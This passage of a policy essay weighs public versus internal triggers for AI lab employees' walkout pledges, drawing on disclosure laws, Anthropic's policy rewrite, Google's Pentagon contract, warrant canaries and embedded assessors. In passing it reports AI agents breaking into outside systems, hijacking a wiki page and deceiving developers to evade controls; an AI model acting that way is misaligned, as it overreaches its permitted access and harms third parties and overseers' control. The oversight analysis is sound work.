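| Statutory filing or fine | Officials, who keep many filings secret | To the day, but often long after the conduct | The lab broke a rule or had a serious incident |
| Announced pause, or its end | The lab | To the announcement, which may not be the day training stopped or restarted | Training became dangerous, or the lab thinks it is safe again |

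A model release is the easiest of these events to see, since a lab can't sell a model in secret. But it comes too late for a red line about training, and signatories could wait indefinitely for a release if a lab keeps its best model for its own research. California's SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), wouldn't count that model as deployed, because it counts a model as deployed only when the lab makes it available to third parties for use.

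A pause is visible only if the lab chooses to talk about it. OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August 2026 and then resumed under tighter controls, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). eWeek described only a pause in the largest planned run of reinforcement learning. Employees who had pledged to act if training resumed before the safeguards were ready would have known roughly when it resumed, but most would have had only the company's word on the state of the safeguards.

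Companies don't always give their real reasons for their decisions. When Google left the Pentagon's drone contest in February, it officially cited a lack of resources, but its records reportedly referred to an ethics review.

### Missing reports and hidden deadlines

People can notice that a report is missing only if they know when it was due. SB 53 requires a lab to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, which the law defines as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. On the day of a release, anyone can check the lab's website for the report.

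The duty covers new models and "substantially modified" versions of old ones. Each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so a lab could argue that an important release is a minor update.

Other deadlines start on a day that only the lab knows. In February 2026, Anthropic promised to publish a discussion of certain risky internal models within 30 days of *determining* that it had one. An outsider who saw no discussion couldn't tell whether the lab had made that determination ten days ago, had made it forty days ago and missed the deadline, or had never made it. Anthropic revised its approach to such updates in May, but any deadline that starts with a private discovery has the same problem.

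A regular publication schedule is easier to check, but it can delay disclosure. Anthropic published a Risk Report on 14 August that covered events up to 15 July. If it takes the full six months allowed to publish the next one, a crossing on 16 July could stay out of these reports for about seven months.

### When the event is the red line

Signatories object to some public events in themselves, while other public events are only proxies for a hidden danger they object to. To tell the two apart, signatories can imagine that the event has happened without the hidden danger. The event is their red line if they would still object, and a proxy if they would be relieved.

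Whether a visible event crosses a red line depends on what the employee who signed the pledge objects to. Suppose a lab signs a contract that lets an army use its model for anything legal. One employee thinks no lab should give an army that much freedom, so for her the contract itself crosses the line. Her colleague objects only to machines killing people without a human decision. For him the contract is a proxy for uses that even the lab may be unable to see, and he might stay if the army used the model only to schedule lorry repairs.

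Whether a release without a safety report crosses the line also depends on what the person pledging cares about. It does for someone who thinks the public is entitled to the report. For someone who worries about skipped tests, it is only evidence, because the lab may have run the tests and be late publishing the report. A fine is nearly always a proxy for what the lab did, since few people would quit just because their employer had to pay a million dollars.

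A pledge can use both kinds of event, but its signatories should know which they have chosen. If the event is the red line itself, it can't be a false alarm once everyone agrees that it happened. With a proxy, some signatories may want to wait for more evidence while others think the pledge already obliges them to leave.

### Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic introduced a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. If an employee's red line was "the lab drops its promise to pause", publishing the new text crossed it, and she could have seen this without a leak or a colleague with access to restricted information. Anthropic's website lists nine versions of the policy, each with the date it took effect.

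The old text, Anthropic's version 2.2 of May 2025, set out which safeguards each level of capability required. If a model needed the ASL-3 protections and Anthropic couldn't provide them immediately, the company could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. It would also check whether any model still in training was as capable as that one. If so, Anthropic promised to "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". The company activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025, so by February the general promise mattered mostly for higher levels, whose safeguards it had left largely undefined.

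The new text turns the stricter safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, with the admission that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
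- **Competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good.

Everyone could see Anthropic replace its old promise, but few people could tell if it broke the new one. A breach of the old promise would already have been hard to see, because it depended on comparing unreleased models. The new promise also depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe about their rivals, which would make a breach even harder to see. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether these situations apply.

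People also disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Under a footnote in the old policy, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, conclude that this clause made all the old commitments conditional in principle, though Anthropic had let people believe the pause was binding. They also point out that the company did not lower any existing protections. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow the matter closely think Anthropic broke its commitments.

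Someone who had pledged to leave if Anthropic dropped its "unconditional" promise to pause could have ended up arguing about whether Anthropic ever made one. She would have done better to quote the exact sentence from the policy in her pledge and promise to act if it disappeared, which anyone can check in five minutes. The pledge should also name the definitions that the sentence relies on, because a lab can keep the wording of a promise and change what its terms mean. Anthropic, for example, reworded its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and revised it again in July.

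A trigger as broad as "the lab amends its framework" would have been met five times between February and July. Some of the amendments were minor. The July one mattered for pledges because it cut the guaranteed readership of full Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to 200 people. That reduces the number of people who could notice that a red line was crossed, but probably few signatories would have thought to include such a change in a pledge.

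Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite are also relevant to the invented pledge about level X. Anthropic explained that its capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't say for certain whether they had passed it. Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because the declaration could force an expensive upgrade or a pause. A pledge triggered by the lab's own declaration would also discourage the lab from making one, and the threat of a walkout would add to its reluctance.

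### What the law makes labs publish

California's SB 53 already makes some events public and sends others only to officials, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January:

| What the law requires | California | New York | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety framework from large developers | Yes | Yes | Everyone |
| The reasons for changing it | Within 30 days | Within 30 days | Everyone |
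| A transparency report on a new model | By the day of release | Yes | Everyone |
| A report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours | Officials |
| An annual report by the state | From 2027, anonymised | Yes | The legislature and governor in California; everyone in New York |

The public documents can be incomplete because California lets a lab remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though the lab must normally describe the kind of material it removed and explain why. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer has followed its framework, unless the lab made them reasonably and in good faith. A plain statement such as "we followed our framework" should therefore be somewhat more trustworthy than ordinary publicity.

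The facts most relevant to the invented red line go to officials. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. If a lab were using a dangerous unreleased model for its own research, the risk should appear in these summaries. Signatories can't ask the state for the summaries or for incident reports, because both are exempt from public records requests. The anonymised annual report won't help much, because a signatory who read that "a developer" had reported an incident couldn't tell whether it was her own lab.

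Even officials won't hear about everything. The definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A lab could plausibly argue that a break-in like the one at Hugging Face doesn't qualify.

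Incident reports may be somewhat more widely available in New York than in California. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the RAISE Act expands access to them, and a new state office will publish an annual report on AI safety. But the law firm Davis Polk explains that the incident reports go first to the Department of Financial Services, so signatories may not get to read them.

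The lab has the least control over a lawsuit or a fine. In California, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. New York's limits are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. "The attorney general sues the lab for breaking its framework" would be a fairly good trigger, because an official who can demand documents has looked at the case. A suit also comes before a fine. But the attorney general might sue a year or more after the conduct, or might know of a violation and decide not to sue.

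Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor's finding that a lab had ignored its framework could be an excellent trigger, as long as signatories can read the finding and don't just learn that an audit took place.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. EU law requires officials to protect the confidential information they obtain, so signatories can expect to see an announced penalty but not the full evaluation behind it.

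### Google's Pentagon deal

Google's staff learned from the press that the company had signed a classified contract with the Pentagon, and no law obliged Google to tell them. Much of the account of what happened inside the company comes from Alexander Turner, a former DeepMind researcher who campaigned against the deal for two months and resigned over it. He warns readers that they can't verify his descriptions of private conversations.

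Turner says senior managers assured him throughout March 2026 that Google's leaders shared his concerns and wouldn't sign an "all lawful use" deal. He thought they were wrong and circulated a memo explaining why Google would probably give in, but as far as he could tell, it persuaded none of them.

Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Turner found out at 11:45 p.m. through a group on the messaging app Signal. According to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, the first press report came hours after more than 560 Google employees published a letter on the subject. Some of them may have been asking their chief executive to refuse a contract that Google had already signed.

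The Information, a technology publication, broke the news, citing one unnamed person. Reuters could not verify it at first, according to The Standard's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon The Information reports*. By Tuesday afternoon, a Pentagon official had confirmed the agreement to Bloomberg, and a Google spokesperson had said that the company had amended its contract. A signatory who left her job at midnight would have relied on a single anonymous source, but waiting until the next evening would have given her confirmation from both parties.

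The Next Web, Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* and Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) all relied on The Information for the terms. Counting outlets would not have been a good substitute for waiting, because someone applying a pledge that required "reports in three outlets" might have counted the same source three times.

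Turner writes that Google never announced the deal internally. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, quotes another DeepMind researcher, who asked for anonymity and said many staff still didn't know about the deal a week after the signing. The closest thing to an announcement was a memo about "responsible AI" and military partnerships that didn't explicitly acknowledge the deal. Google did not respond to Nolan's questions before publication.

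A fact can be in the newspapers without being common knowledge among the people who signed a pledge about it. An organiser would still need to send every signatory the same notice, but she could attach a news article without revealing confidential information.

This deal would probably have become public without the leak, because a Pentagon official later named Google among the companies that supported "all lawful use cases". But the Pentagon would then have chosen the date. Because of the leak, "Google signs a military contract" worked as a public trigger within hours. If both parties to a classified contract wanted to keep it quiet and nobody talked, the public might never learn that the same trigger had been met.

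### What the contract reportedly allows

The reported terms let the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Nolan reports that they also say the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons that humans don't properly oversee. But Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

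Lawyers and other experts who discussed these terms with Nolan thought the "should not" clause placed no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI compared the terms with OpenAI's contract, which seemed to include some real guarantee against certain kinds of mass surveillance. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so other clauses might weaken that guarantee. The same caution applies to Google's contract, because the public has only the leaked terms and Engadget notes that the full details are classified.

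Three pledges that sound alike would have given three different results:

- **"Google signs a classified contract with the Pentagon."** Both parties confirmed this within a day, so the trigger fired. But it would also have fired for a contract limited to payroll or translation.
- **"Google signs a contract for any lawful use."** The trigger fired if the leaked wording is accurate. Signatories couldn't read the contract to make sure.
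- **"Google signs a contract that permits autonomous weapons."** Management could point to the words "should not be used for", and critics could reply that those words don't bind anyone. The signatories might never have agreed on whether the trigger had fired.

A similar argument has arisen over an older pledge, the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge, which now has 5,218 signatures. It commits signers to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of such weapons. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, and Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, both signed it in 2018 and stayed after the deal. Turner argues that they are supporting such weapons by building the best AI they can for a military that wants to use it in them. A defender could answer that failing to prohibit a use isn't the same as supporting it. The pledge doesn't name an event that would settle the question. Turner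 knows of only one other person who left Google over the deal.

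## What is lost when only public events count

Signatories who rely only on public events pay for it in missed crossings, false alarms and lag.

### How long labs have kept models secret

Delay is the easiest of these losses to measure, because people can often work out afterwards when a model first existed. Suppose a pledge is triggered by the release of a model past level X. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get*, give two examples of how late that trigger could come. OpenAI finished GPT-4's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, about seven months before it released the model. A walkout on release day would have been too late to interrupt that stage. OpenAI also kept o1 secret for ten months.

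The lags look shorter for two models from 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. The dates for Claude Mythos Preview come from Anthropic's system card for the model, and those for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and *Safety overview* (2026).

| Model | What had already happened | What the public then learned | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI had finished pretraining | OpenAI released it in March 2023 | About 7 months |
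| o1 | OpenAI had an early version, "Q-star", by November 2023 | OpenAI released it in September 2024 | At least 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's staff began using it on 24 February 2026 | Anthropic published test results on 7 April | 42 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI was already training it on 20 July 2026 | OpenAI warned about its hacking ability on 7 August | At least 18 days |
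| GPT-6 Astra | The same | OpenAI released it on 3 September | At least 45 days |

The table probably overstates how much secrecy has declined, because the lags start at different stages of a model's development. Mythos Preview had finished pretraining before Anthropic's staff could use it, and Astra may have existed well before 20 July.

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview the same day the company published its rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy. Outsiders could respond to the policy that afternoon but had to wait six weeks for the model's test results. Some people at the company already knew the model was unusual. Anthropic had been worried enough to hold, for the first time, a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use a model widely.

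Pauses in training can also become public late. Press reports placed OpenAI's two-week pause in August, but *Research acceleration* suggests it began around 20 July. OpenAI described the pause on 18 August, about two weeks after it ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It reported the end of a longer pause sooner. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and announced this four days later in *Path to Astra* (2026).

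A lag of a few weeks may also matter more than it used to, because labs now use their newest models to speed up their own work. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on OpenAI's coding agent, as writing that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its release and that it had let the company bring some plans forward by six months.

### Models that stay inside the lab

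If a lab never releases a model, a trigger based on its release never fires. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that people at both companies have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only. That wouldn't necessarily protect anyone outside the companies. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and the models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased.

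The public sometimes learns about an internal model from its results. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI credited an internal model with solving the Navier–Stokes problem. A pledge could use such a result as its trigger, but the result would show only that the lab had a very capable model, not whether anyone was monitoring it.

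Internal-only models already existed by August 2025, when Google's engineers had a coding assistant that outsiders couldn't use. That month, AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) predicted that labs would keep more of their best models to themselves. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar prediction in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026). He argues that releasing a model takes a lot of work that doesn't help the lab build the next one, such as building misuse filters and interfaces, dealing with lawyers and cloud partners, and training the model for tasks like designing slides. He expects the leading lab to decide that it will earn more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling its current models.

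Willison (2026) quotes an argument that every week of delay is expensive for labs because they recoup much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. This probably helps explain why OpenAI released Astra only four weeks after warning about it.

Patel wants a rule that no lab may use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to the model for at least 90 days. He answers the objection that some models are too dangerous to release by saying that such models must be even more dangerous to use for building new ones. His rule would also make a release a much better trigger, because the release would come at least three months before the use that many signatories fear most. But he proposed the rule only on 2 December 2026, and no law requires it.

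Triggers that depend on a lab's own announcements can miss crossings the lab doesn't announce. In early September, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that OpenAI had not disclosed it. A trigger worded "OpenAI discloses an incident" would have missed this, while one worded "credible public evidence of an incident" would have caught it, though late.

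A lab may also misjudge its own model. Anthropic concluded in April that Mythos Preview had not passed its threshold for automated AI research, but it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. If Anthropic was wrong, a trigger that relied on its announcement would have missed the crossing, and outsiders have no easy way to find out. Nobody can say what share of crossings leaves no public trace, because that would require a complete list of crossings.

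### When a release could be a false alarm

False alarms are also hard to count. Suppose level X in the invented pledge is OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, and safeguard Y is monitoring that can stop the model. Most signatories can't see the monitoring, so they might use the release of a Critical model as their proxy. OpenAI's release of Astra on 3 September 2026 would have triggered that proxy, but most signatories couldn't have told whether it was a false alarm.

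By OpenAI's account, the safeguard was in place by the time of the release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitoring of all internal work in which Astra uses tools, with alerts to people who can stop the work. OpenAI had also paused work that didn't meet its new requirements. A signatory who believed this account would consider the release a false alarm.

But the red line is about training, and Astra's training began before these rules did. OpenAI concedes that its earlier monitoring did not cover every training run that used tools, but the monitoring focused on the most advanced runs, so it may well have covered Astra's. A signatory who had read all these documents still couldn't have told whether the release was a false alarm or a late sign that the lab had crossed the line months earlier.

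If 300 people stop work over a false alarm, they lose their pay for nothing. Some of them will also hesitate the next time, which weakens the threat even when the lab does cross the line.

### Jamaica's hurricane bond

Insurers use the term *basis risk* for the difference between the event a contract pays on and the loss the buyer cares about. *Catastrophe bonds*, which governments and insurers use to prepare for disasters, are a clear example. Investors put up money and earn a high return, but they lose some or all of that money if a specified disaster happens. Many of these bonds pay based on a measurement, such as a storm's wind speed or air pressure, rather than on the damage. The bond can pay quickly because nobody has to inspect roofs or argue about repair bills, but it can also pay nothing after a storm that does terrible damage.

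In 2024, Jamaica had a World Bank bond that could pay up to $150 million. Hurricane Beryl struck that July, and the prime minister declared the whole island a disaster area. The bond paid nothing because the air pressure had not fallen far enough. Insurance Journal (2025) says Jamaica narrowly missed the payout. The Bretton Woods Project (2024), which criticised the bond, called its conditions extremely specific, and Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024) described wider concern that such bonds favour investors.

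Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025. On 7 November, the World Bank (2025) announced that an outside firm had used the storm's central pressure and path to calculate that Jamaica's catastrophe bond should pay in full. According to Business Insurance's *Jamaica to receive full $150 million cat bond payout*, Jamaica was to receive the money by 1 December.

An expert quoted by Artemis, a news site about this market, points out that Beryl also made $207 million available to Jamaica from a credit line, which the country apparently didn't need to use. Jamaica has since bought a larger bond, with $200 million of cover for four hurricane seasons, according to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026). A trigger that sometimes misses an event can evidently still be worth having if it isn't the only one.

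Pledges differ from the bond in several ways. A lab can postpone a release to avoid a walkout, but the parties to the bond can't change a hurricane's air pressure to avoid a payout. The storm measurements came from the US National Hurricane Center, which had no stake in the bond, whereas most public information about a lab comes from the lab itself. Insurers can also use long records of storms to estimate how often a trigger will miss, but nobody has a comparable record of crossed red lines.

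When a pledge is triggered by mistake, much of the harm falls on the people who signed it. Investors, by contrast, lose money if a bond pays out after a mild storm, but they accepted that risk in return for profits that averaged about 15% at the time of Beryl.

### A comparison with invented numbers

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose the lab crosses the red line 100 times. Signatories learn of 60 crossings and can credibly tell others about a quarter of those, so an internal trigger fires 15 times. A public proxy fires in time for 25 of the 100 crossings.

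Now suppose crossings occur in one month out of ten, so these 100 crossings are spread over 1,000 months. In a month without a crossing, the internal trigger has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the proxy has a 10% chance.

| | Internal trigger | Public proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Fires in the 100 months with a crossing | 15 | 25 |
| Fires in the 900 months without one | 9 | 90 |
| Fires in total | 24 | 115 |
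| Chance that a firing means a real crossing | 63% | 22% |

The proxy catches more crossings than the internal trigger, but nearly four out of five of its alarms are false. To be as trustworthy, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.7%.

These results depend heavily on how often the lab crosses the line. If it did so every other month, the line would really have been crossed 94% of the times the internal trigger fired and 71% of the times the proxy did. If it did so in one month out of a hundred, the figures would be 13% and 2.5%. A proxy is therefore a particularly poor guide to the rare, extreme events that many signatories presumably worry about most.

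There is a simple rule for which trigger catches more. Let *k* be the share of crossings that signatories learn of, *s* the share of those that they can credibly pass on, and *t* the share that leave a public trace in time. The internal trigger catches *k* × *s* of all crossings and the proxy catches *t*, so the proxy catches more when

*t* > *k* × *s*.

In the example, *t* is 0.25 and *k* × *s* is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. Even if signatories learned of every crossing, the internal trigger would only match the proxy, because they could still pass on only a quarter of what they learned. If they learned of 60 crossings but could pass on half, the trigger would catch 30, more than the proxy's 25. The main weakness in this example is that people who know about a crossing usually can't convince their colleagues of it.

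A pledge deters a lab by raising the chance of a walkout if the lab crosses the red line, so catching more crossings doesn't necessarily deter the lab more. With the internal trigger, a crossing raises the chance of a walkout from 1% to 15%, or by 14 percentage points. With the proxy, it raises the chance from 10% to 25%, or by 15 points. The proxy catches two thirds more crossings but barely deters the lab more, because the lab faces a 10% chance of a walkout even when it behaves well.

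### The case for each kind of trigger

The best argument for using only public triggers is that people can act on them together. Hannah doesn't have to risk her job by telling anyone, and Omar doesn't have to wonder whether the others believe her. A public trigger also works when no signatory is inside the relevant compartment. If *k* × *s* is close to zero, as it could be for a secret project with five staff, even a poor public proxy will catch more than an internal trigger. The false-alarm arithmetic also doesn't apply to employees whose red line is the public event itself.

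The best argument for internal triggers is that they are about what the signatories actually object to. They can apply to a dangerous model that is never released, and they can take effect during training. They are also harder for management to get around, because management can't be sure who knows what or whom they will tell.

A lab that knows which public event will cause a walkout can avoid or delay that event. It could give a model only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and argue that this isn't a release. It could also move the work to a model that the pledge doesn't name. OpenAI's figures suggest that this might be easy, although no pledge was involved. After OpenAI tightened security for Astra on 7 August, the computing power it used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. Increased use on other models offset about 85% of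 the drop, as researchers found other uses for the chips.

In the invented example, the proxy detects 25 crossings and the internal trigger detects 15. If the lab hid or delayed the public traces of 10 of those 25 crossings, the proxy would detect no more than the internal trigger and would still produce its false alarms.

Signatories could also use both triggers and act when either one fires. If the two fire independently, the pair would catch about 36 of the 100 crossings. The chance of a walkout would rise 25 points, from about 11% in a month without a crossing to 36% in a month with one, which would make the pair a much stronger deterrent than either trigger alone. But the triggers probably aren't independent, because a crossing that many employees know about is more likely to reach the press. If the internal trigger caught only crossings that the proxy also caught, the pair would catch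 no more than 25.

Acting when either trigger fires would also mean about 98 false alarms in the 900 months without a crossing. Requiring both to fire would cut these to about one, but only about 4 of the 100 crossings would then activate the pledge.

It may be better to combine public events and internal evidence by attaching a different action to each. A public event could oblige signatories to jointly ask the lab a question, such as whether safeguard Y was running throughout training, and only internal evidence of a crossing would oblige them to stop work. The proxy's 90 false alarms would then lead to 90 unnecessary questions, which would annoy management but wouldn't cost anyone six months' pay. However, the lab could answer falsely or refuse to answer, so the signatories would need some way to check.

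## Ways to show signatories an internal fact without a leak

Signatories who ask their lab whether safeguard Y was running need a way to check the answer, ideally without anyone breaking a confidentiality agreement. The lab could publish regular statements, let in outside assessors or tell its whole staff. Employees could also send private reports to an *escrow*, a trusted intermediary that keeps the reports sealed until enough of them match.

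| Device | What goes in | Who sees it | What signatories learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular statement | What the lab's managers know | The people who draft the statement | "No crossing this quarter", or silence | Silence can have an innocent cause |
| Embedded assessor | Documents, logs, models and interviews | The assessor's team | A published finding, often without the evidence | The lab sets the terms |
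| Escrow | Employees' private reports | Nobody, until enough reports match | That several insiders reported the same crossing | Too few insiders may report |
| Disclosure to all staff | A decision or a breach | Every cleared employee | The same as their colleagues | The lab writes it, perhaps months later |

### A statement that stops appearing

The lab could post the same statement on the first day of every quarter: "In the past three months we have not trained a model past level X without safeguard Y." The pledge would be triggered if a quarter began without it. Every signatory could notice the omission that morning without anyone leaking a secret.

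This works only if signatories treat silence as a bad sign. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained in 1981 why they often should. Imagine that a lab monitors some share of its training runs and can publish the true figure or stay silent, but can't lie. Signatories think every figure from 0 to 100% is equally likely, so they guess that a silent lab monitors about 50%. Any lab above 50% will publish its figure. The remaining silent labs must then be below 50%, so signatories will guess 25%, and labs between 25% and 50% will want to publish too. This continues until only a lab that monitors nothing has no reason to publish. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

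When a red line is yes-or-no, a lab that hasn't crossed it gains by saying so. A lab that stays silent has therefore probably crossed it.

The argument assumes that the lab can't lie and that it knows the truth. California's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk makes lying risky but not impossible. A lab can also be wrong in good faith. On 18 July 2026, OpenAI could have sincerely declared that its agents hadn't broken into another company, because it didn't find the evidence until two days later.

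A harder problem is that a lab can have an innocent reason for silence. Its lawyers may dislike the wording, or its security team may worry about what rivals could infer. In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed that unravelling can be incomplete if the audience thinks a silent company may not have the information. Legal and security excuses have a similar effect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab crosses the line in one quarter out of ten, always goes silent when it does, and never lies. What silence reveals then depends on how often the lab is silent in the other quarters:

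| Chance of silence in a quarter without a crossing | Chance that a silence means a crossing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 5% | 69% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 50% | 18% |

A lab that wanted to weaken the trigger could skip a few statements while few people had signed the pledge and blame its lawyers each time.

People may also read too little into silence. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in an experiment published in 2021. One player saw a number and could reveal it truthfully or hide it, and the other had to guess it. Players tended to hide low numbers, but the guessers didn't fully allow for this and guessed too high on average. A pledge can correct for this with a rule that a missing statement counts as a crossing.

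### The record of warrant canaries

The closest thing to a real test is the warrant canary, a statement that some internet companies publish as long as they have received no secret government order.

Riseup, an email provider popular with activists, stopped renewing its canary in late 2016. Its users could reasonably fear that the government was reading activists' mail. In February 2017, Riseup explained that it had complied with two sealed FBI warrants, one about a gang that extorted money by knocking websites offline and the other about ransomware. Many users would probably not have objected to either. Riseup had worded the canary so broadly that renewing it would have broken a gag order, and it later narrowed the wording.

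Reddit included a canary in its transparency report for 2014 and left it out of the next one. When users asked about this, the chief executive said he was following advice not to comment either way. Users could see that the canary was missing but couldn't find out why.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, helped run a website that tracked dozens of canaries, and closed it in 2016 after about a year. Some canaries had vanished and come back, some had vanished along with the company's whole website, and some companies had failed to update theirs. The foundation concluded that readers could only speculate about what a missing canary meant.

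A lab's statement could be more informative than this. Outside classified work, the law doesn't usually forbid a lab to admit that it skipped a safeguard, so the lab would have fewer innocent reasons for withholding the statement than a company under a gag order. Narrow wording, a fixed date and a named executive's signature would remove some of the remaining doubt. Signatories might also allow a week's grace, so that 300 people don't stop work because someone in the legal department is on holiday.

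METR, the evaluation group that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, already publishes something similar on a small scale. Its reports on labs include a standard statement about what the lab redacted. For example, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions unless the text says otherwise. Regular readers would notice if METR left this statement out.

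### Assessors inside the lab

An *embedded assessor* is an outside evaluator who works inside a lab and has some right to publish. Assessors could provide an outside check of the evidence, which a lab's own statement lacks.

Anthropic set out its terms for METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). Six METR staff get company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues, and compares the METR staff to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks.

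OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced narrower agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research and METR test models for misbehaviour, Transluce reviews OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire studies what happens inside the models.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
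|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, records and staff, which vary by assessor |
| Can the lab stop publication? | It has no veto | It can request delays, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| What can the lab redact? | Narrow, preset categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Confidential information more generally |
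| What can assessors reveal about redactions? | That they exist, and whether METR finds them justified | For Apollo and Transluce, how they affected the conclusions |

Many safety researchers thought OpenAI's programme fell far short of what the company had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the access doesn't meet Altman's commitment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

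A delay in publishing assessors' findings could matter a great deal for a pledge. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. That is sensible for a security hole, which criminals could otherwise use. But if assessors find that safeguard Y was missing, the lab could install it during the delay and finish the training run before any signatory heard about it.

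Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to lab employees, and has only authority that Anthropic can take back. The last objection is probably the most serious for a pledge, since Anthropic could end the arrangement just before METR gave an embarrassing answer. However, everyone would see that METR had left, so signatories could make a lab ending its assessor's access a separate public trigger.

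Preparing files for outside assessors can also lead a lab to discover facts that nobody inside it knew. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 test transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had got into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to give to METR, staff found a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and reported finding no others as severe (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

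### METR's verdict on Anthropic's risk report

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives a good idea of what signatories might get from an assessor. For this October review of Anthropic's August report, the reviewers relied entirely on the internal version. They worked under older, stricter terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it, but Anthropic made no redactions.

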